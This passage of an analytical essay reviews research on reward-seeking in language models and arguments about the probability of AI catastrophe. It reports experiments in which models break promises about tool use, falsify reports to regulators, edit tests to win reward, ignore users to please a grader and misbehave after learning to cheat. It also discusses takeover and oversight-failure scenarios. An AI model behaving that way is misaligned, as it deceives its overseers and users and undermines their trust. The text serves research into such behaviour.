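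That last result fits the selection formula, in which a motive that starts with zero probability stays at zero. So the behaviour a model learned from human text limits what later training can select, at least until training leads the model to try something new. Because a table of probabilities has no goals, the experiment shows how a by-product spreads, but not whether the by-product in a large model could be a final goal.

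Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that the by-products can be serious. A model rewarded for cheating on tasks tends to behave badly on unrelated prompts as well. Inoculation prompting partly prevents this by reducing the conflict between what developers reward and what they ask for, for example by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on this occasion. The rewarded behaviour can be the same with or without this instruction, so the effect of the reward on other behaviour must depend partly on what the model learns about why it gets the reward. This evidence is about behaviour on test prompts, and a model could give a malicious answer without having any lasting malicious aim.

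### Teaching a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked which of several preferences a model acts on when it knows about all of them. This is close to asking whether information about human wishes ends up in a system's goals or only in its knowledge.

They began with harmless choices of coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, and the result is the same. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred comprehensions and users who preferred loops. The other copy got documents with these preferences swapped. Both then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

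$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants them}) - R(\text{users want them})$$

where R is the proportion of answers with comprehensions. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. For most of their analysis the researchers used the difference in log-odds, which stays informative when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent.

The swap was necessary because earlier tests with a single preference had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. It was pleasing the leadership, but a single-preference test would have made it look as if it cared about European law. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose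 whatever they think the tester wants to see.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers give several plausible reasons, including that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its role least well. The exception is still a reason to treat small gaps with caution.

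They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at remembering the documents.

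Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The table gives the proportion of runs in which the model broke its promise.

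| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed its behaviour little. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators.

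This is good evidence that the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it thought the grader wanted during one training run. It bears on Gyges's claim that development in small steps is unlikely to go suddenly wrong unless researchers badly misjudge how far they have gone or how well they understand what they have built. Here, many small updates greatly changed why the model kept its promises. The researchers did detect the change, as Gyges would hope, but they needed an elaborate method because a model that is honest to please its grader looks like an honest model as long as the grader rewards honesty.

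### From reward-seeking to final goals

The experiments don't measure final goals. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means, perhaps so that nobody will modify it before it can pursue something else. Both count as reward-seekers under their definition. The difference matters for forecasting, because a model that seeks approval as a means could have almost any final goal, and it may stop seeking approval once approval is no longer useful.

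A model may also seek reward in some settings and not in others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks, and suggest that the same model might think about graders while coding and about the user's satisfaction in ordinary conversation. If so, the model may have no single final goal to assign a probability to. Their tasks were mostly short and simple, and they say that longer ones may give different results.

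A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned graders in about 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as a striking case, the user asked for an odd number while a block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately ignored the user. Højmark and colleagues also describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was therefore using what it knew about the grader, but a system with almost any final goal might do the same if a high score helped it achieve that goal.

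The same kind of training also seems to produce more reward-seeking in some models than in others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they could get a reward by editing the tests that checked their work. Højmark and colleagues measured both models before and after that training, averaging over three authorities that competed with the grader. The gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Some of the difference may come from the invented documents, which were about OpenAI and so may have affected Kimi, a model from another company, less. But Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster.

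In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on a different model but found no increase in reward-seeking. The model was Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a set of tests decides the score.) Olmo's training may not have this effect. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the documents didn't influence the model as intended. vigji has released the code, documents and outputs, so other researchers can investigate.

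The o3 result comes from a single run of a single model family, without the safety training that developers would normally add before release. It is therefore one observation from an earlier stage of the training-induced distribution. The 78-point gap measures how sensitive one model is to what it has learned about its grader. It does not mean that the next model has a 78 per cent chance of being a reward-seeker.

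### More varied training

A general reason to expect reward-seeking to spread is that working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly all tasks, while a habit such as always ending a function in a certain way helps with only a few. Højmark and colleagues think this makes reward-seeking a natural result of large amounts of reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* expresses the idea in a simple mathematical model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough diversity, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. When starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each time the starting probability falls tenfold, diversity therefore has to grow by a roughly constant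 factor. If that factor were 5, a starting probability 100 times smaller would require 25 times as much diversity.

Measurements from real training matter more here than toy models, which are easy to build so that they give the expected answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which earlier discussions had mostly described in words. The researchers checked the method on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Because the method deals with how often a model shows a trait, it has the same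 difficulty as the o3 experiments in telling a final goal from a means.

If the prediction is right, reward-seeking is a better candidate than paperclips for the goal G in Yudkowsky's pragmatic inevitability, since it could arise from many methods, whatever the developers were trying to teach. It would fit a worry Yudkowsky attributes to Christiano, that people may only be able to adequately supervise goals about a system's own sensory data. But the result for Olmo 3 is some evidence against inevitability, and "satisfy the grader" is an odd single goal, because what it requires changes with the grader. A model that satisfies a careful grader might do very little harm while the grader is watching.

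Varied training would also link intelligence to goals in a way the orthogonality thesis permits. Developers train models on many kinds of task to make them more broadly capable. If the same variety makes reward-seeking more common, more capable models will be more likely to seek reward. A model's high capability would then be evidence about its goals, even if intelligence itself had no effect on them.

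## The premise that has to be added

To get from the orthogonality thesis to a forecast, one has to add a premise with a probability in it. Here is one way to make the argument valid:

1. Almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee a harmless goal.
2. The probability that a highly capable system has a harmful final goal is at least *p*.
3. If a highly capable system has a harmful final goal, the probability that it causes a catastrophe is at least *q*.
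4. Therefore, the probability that a highly capable system causes a catastrophe is at least *p* × *q*.

If *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is at least 15 per cent. Step 2 is the *likelihood premise*. Steps 2 and 3 imply the conclusion without step 1, the orthogonality thesis. We include the thesis to answer people who think intelligence guarantees good goals and therefore set *p* at zero. It belonged in the early arguments for AI risk, and people went wrong only when they treated it as nearly sufficient for the conclusion.

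### Four conclusions and what they need

The required strength of the likelihood premise depends on the conclusion. In the table, P is the probability that a highly capable system has a harmful final goal.

| Conclusion | Weakest premise to add to the thesis |
|---|---|
| A harmful goal is possible. | None |
| The chance of a harmful goal is too large to ignore. | P is above some threshold, which depends on the stakes. |
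| A harmful goal is more likely than not. | P is above 1/2. |
| A harmful goal is nearly certain. | P is close to 1, say at least 0.99. |

The first conclusion follows from the thesis if at least one harmful goal is not among the thesis's exceptions, and making paperclips seems to be such a goal. In the other rows, the added premise is little more than the conclusion stated as a number. Adding it makes the argument valid, but won't persuade anyone who doubted the conclusion unless there are independent reasons for the number. It helps to break P into parts and ask what would support each.

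### Three numbers the thesis doesn't set

Suppose developers aim at a harmless goal. Let *h* be the chance that they succeed in installing it, *m* the probability that the system's goal is harmful if they miss, and *c* the chance that growing intelligence corrects a harmful goal. Then

$$P = (1 - h) \times m \times (1 - c)$$

This doesn't assume that the three numbers are independent, because *m* applies only to misses and *c* only to harmful misses. The table gives three made-up cases.

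| Case | *h* | *m* | *c* | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers usually succeed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 5% |
| Developers usually fail | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 | 89% |
| Developers usually fail, but intelligence usually corrects the goal | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 9% |

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with all three. It rules out only guaranteed correction, so *c* could be 0.999, which would bring the 89 per cent down to about 0.09 per cent. It leaves *h* open because a system could have either the goal its developers wanted or some other one. It also leaves *m* open because the goals they might install by mistake include harmless ones. Estimating *h* and *m* requires evidence about how training works, and estimating *c* requires evidence about whether goals change as systems become more intelligent.

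P can't be larger than the smallest of the three factors (1 − *h*), *m* and (1 − *c*). For a harmful goal to be more likely than not, each factor must be above a half, but that isn't enough, since three factors of 60 per cent give only 21.6 per cent. If the factors are equal, each has to be about 79 per cent to make P a half. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has to be extremely confident about all three questions, since equal factors must each be about 99.7 per cent to make P 99 per cent. But someone can be fairly optimistic about all three and still think the risk is at least 1 per cent, because three factors of 22 per cent are enough for that.

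The formula leaves out the possibility that intelligence turns a harmless goal into a harmful one. Taylor's argument about changing ontologies is a reason to take this seriously. In the first case, 95 per cent of systems start with harmless goals. If one in ten of those goals became harmful, P would rise from 5 to 14.5 per cent.

### Do high stakes make a number unnecessary?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. One might conclude from this principle that nobody needs to estimate P when human extinction is at stake.

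The principle lowers the threshold in the second row of the table but doesn't remove it. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. On a simple expected-loss calculation, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than

$$\frac{C}{L}$$

If a loss would be a million times as bad as the precaution against it, the precaution is justified when the probability of the loss is above one in a million. That threshold is very low, but we still need a reason to think the actual probability is above it. The threshold is higher for more burdensome precautions, so a probability that justifies paying for research might not justify a worldwide ban on AI.

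Price offers his own "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He bases it on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. The thesis doesn't show that the risk from AI is even that high. If *h* were 0.9999, *m* were 0.01 and *c* were 0.9, P would be exactly one in ten million. Hardly anyone would defend those figures, given how often training produces behaviour that developers didn't want, but that objection rests on evidence about training, not on the thesis.

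Making the loss infinite doesn't help either. Any probability above zero would then be enough, however far-fetched the disaster. The same reasoning would justify banning AI in case it destroys us, and also building it as fast as possible in case only AI can save us from some other disaster. Price discusses a version of this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, in which tiny probabilities of enormous losses seem to prohibit almost everything. He replies that it isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an estimate of the probability.

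The precautionary principle has the same gap. In a discussion of *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Kate Vredenburgh considers a version that rules out policies with a "suitable likelihood" of very serious harm, but someone has to decide which likelihoods are suitable. She also points out that the risk from AI may build up gradually, so that no single year of development seems to cross the threshold.

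### Where a lower bound could come from

A lower bound doesn't have to be precise. Price notes that the probabilities used in managing risk are often rough and contested, but that people have to work with them when they can't avoid a choice. For example, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Either figure would have been more useful than knowing only that an explosion was possible.

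One way to support a lower bound is to consider how reassuring arguments might fail. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that an expert's tiny figure for the probability of disaster depends on the calculation being sound. The full probability also has to allow for the chance that it isn't.

Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a billion according to some argument, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original figure. This is a good reason not to accept a minuscule estimate for AI, since no argument that capable systems will have harmless goals is anywhere near 99.9 per cent reliable. But the calculation also requires an estimate of how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed, here 1 per cent, and finding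 a flaw doesn't provide that estimate.

Surveys show little agreement on any bound. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The models' answers were much closer together, with a mean of 10.2 per cent, but they add only weak evidence because the models learned from human writing, which includes estimates of this risk. Anyone who gives the researchers' average even a little weight will put the risk far above Price's bar. However, these are estimates of existential risk, which also depends on what systems with harmful goals could do and whether people could stop them.

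### Who has to prove what

Another way to avoid estimating P is to claim that, since intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, anyone who expects AI to be safe has to prove it. Price gives a respectable argument for placing the burden there, citing the philosopher Heather Douglas. She observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so serious. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, it makes sense to demand more evidence from the side that risks making the worse one.

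But a burden of proof only determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A jury may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, and a doctor may order tests for a patient who probably has indigestion. We could require developers to show that a system is safe even if we thought it probably was. That requirement doesn't make the system any more likely to be harmful, so someone who relies on it hasn't shown that a harmful goal is probable.

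In the formula, a guarantee of correction would make *c* equal to 1 and P equal to zero. Without the guarantee, P can be anything up to (1 − *h*) × *m*. If developers succeed nine times out of ten and half their failures are harmful, that maximum is 5 per cent, even if intelligence never corrects a goal. So we may still have good reason to be fairly optimistic even if an optimist's best argument is refuted.

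### Plausible, but not proved

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey the main arguments for catastrophic risk. They use the thesis mostly to answer the objection that very capable systems would come to have motives like ours. They then discuss AI researcher Ben Goertzel's observation that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop. Human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain these goals.

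This makes the thesis less important than it seems. It could be true of nearly every goal and still be irrelevant, if the few goals that training produces are harmless. If training tends to produce one harmful goal that is compatible with high intelligence, we would be no safer even if the thesis were false of nearly every other goal. Bales and his co-authors conclude that arguments about power-seeking should pay more attention to the goals systems are likely to have. They want anyone with strong reasons to think those goals will be "essentially arbitrary" to state the reasons more clearly. They give critics the same advice, since one well-known argument against instrumental convergence assumes that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires.

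Their own case relies on training. In one experiment they describe, a system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to collect shields, which protected it, and went on collecting them in places with no monsters. This is evidence that *h* is below 1, but much weaker evidence about *m*, because collecting unnecessary shields does no harm. For *c*, they point out that people have threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing the moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to doubt that correction is reliable in humans, though an AI might be better or worse at it. They advise readers to take the arguments as aiming at "plausibility rather than very high probability or proof", which corresponds to the second row of the table.

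### Grace's basic case

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out an argument that does include a likelihood premise. The argument is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, that the outcomes such systems pursue will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, and that the future will very likely be bad if most of them have bad goals. Grace gives these reasons for the claim about goals: nobody knows how to specify human values, small departures from them might be disastrous, and training will generally produce goals other than the intended ones. The resulting "randomly aberrant goals" are probably bad enough to cause extinction.

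In the formula, this amounts to a low *h* and an *m* close to 1. The word "randomly" affects *m* most. If a miss could land anywhere among all possible goals, it might well be harmful, but if misses tend to land near the target, many of them could be harmless. Grace argues that the second possibility deserves more attention. People's values differ from one another even after a lot of reflection, so there is a whole region of acceptable values, and an AI only has to land somewhere inside it. Whether developers can get close enough is, as Grace puts it, "a quantitative one". We could express this as

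$$m = P(d > r \mid \text{miss})$$

where *d* is how far the system's values are from the intended ones and *r* is how far they can be before the result is harmful. The thesis doesn't tell us *d* or *r*.

Grace compares values to faces. A drawing that leaves out the nose no longer looks like a normal face, and Yudkowsky has argued that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of human values could ruin the future. But AI systems trained on many photographs almost never generate faces without noses. If they learn values as well as they learn faces, *d* may be very small. This is a good objection to arguments in which a programmer writes down human values from memory. It is less reassuring if a system learns what people want and only pretends to want the same, and Grace agrees that such a system's real goals could be "just about anything".

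A goal that differs from ours might also give a system no reason to take over. Someone who only wants to win the game of chess in front of them shouldn't spend years gathering resources first. One of Grace's goals is to find romance, and world domination might in principle help with that, but not enough to be worth the trouble. An AI might find taking over much easier than a person would, but the argument works only if it is easy enough to be the best plan for most goals.

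Grace also rewrites the whole argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that aren't exactly human ones, and they can do things no individual can, yet most people don't expect them to end humanity. Corporations differ from AI systems in obvious ways, such as being made of people, but Grace thinks the argument should mention these differences if its conclusion depends on them. Grace ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" and says it is hard to see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

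Yudkowsky and Soares do think human extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, they argue that an AI might follow instructions at first and then pursue any of a huge number of outcomes, most of which are incompatible with our survival. For example, it might replace people with puppets, an option it never had in training. The essay accepts that this argument has some force but denies that it justifies their confidence. That seems right, since this is another counting argument. *IABIED Book Review* identifies the difficulty of alignment as the claim that sophisticated critics most often dispute, and notes that many of the book's recommendations, such as pausing development, depend on it. But if the stakes are as high as Yudkowsky and Soares think, a much lower probability of extinction could be enough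 to justify a pause.

### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk by considering four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because people ban the research (a cultural plateau). If it does become that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people might detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply together the chances of each failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows some of their examples.

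| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the chances they give each way of surviving differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and his co-authors think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. For example, if there is at least a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge, keeping the risk below 5 per cent requires at least a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight will save us.

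The authors say their approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". This usefully makes optimists explain why they expect us to survive, but it also affects the numbers. Even with a seemingly moderate 50 per cent chance for each story, the risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3 per cent if there were five stories instead of four. As with goals, the answer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, so the estimates need their own justification.

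On alignment, Cappelen and colleagues do offer reasons. They first reject the idea that AI systems form goals at random. They argue that companies compete and want AI workers that will promote their success, so these systems will favour some people over others. Most goals also require scarce resources, which could bring AI systems into conflict with us. If developers built a system with no interest in human affairs, they would try again until they had a usable one. These are claims about what developers want and do, so they are at least the right kind of evidence for a likelihood premise.

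Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflict doesn't imply destruction. Nation-states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but this alone doesn't give us much reason to expect them to destroy humanity. We would also want to know how they would do it, for example through nuclear weapons and the people who control them. Instrumental convergence doesn't get us from conflict to destruction, because it doesn't establish how much power a system would seek. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest. Svarc thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim, that seeking power is a system's best option for a wide range of plausible goals, even if it destroys humanity. In the formula, this is a dispute about *m*, since developers might often miss their target and end up with systems whose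 goals conflict with ours but aren't catastrophic.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never meant to prove that alignment will fail, only to lower the probability that it succeeds. They add that states deter each other because their powers are roughly comparable, which might not be true of humans and a superintelligence. An AI might also live in hostile conditions, with people constantly replacing it and frustrating its goals, which would make its desire for power more dangerous. They think it is enough if this takes "a few percentage points" off the chance of alignment. The reply is fair, because Svarc's objection is much stronger against a prediction of destruction than against a lower bound of 5 per cent. But the conclusion then depends on how much each consideration lowers the probability, which they mostly estimate by judgement.

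The long time frame also matters. If oversight had a 1 per cent chance of failing in each decade, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 years would be about 95 per cent. Someone who thinks the next system is very likely to be safe can therefore agree that disaster is likely eventually, so a likelihood premise has to specify which systems and what period it covers.

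Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects to the lower bound because the four stories may not cover every way to survive. There might, for example, be many superhuman systems, with the friendly ones restraining the others. Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, which usually works well enough. However, an upper bound can't by itself show that the risk is at least 5 per cent. If the four stories leave a 6.25 per cent risk and there is a 30 per cent chance that something not on the list would save us, the risk falls to about 4.4 per cent. To keep their lower bound, Cappelen and colleagues need a further premise about how unlikely the missing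 stories are.
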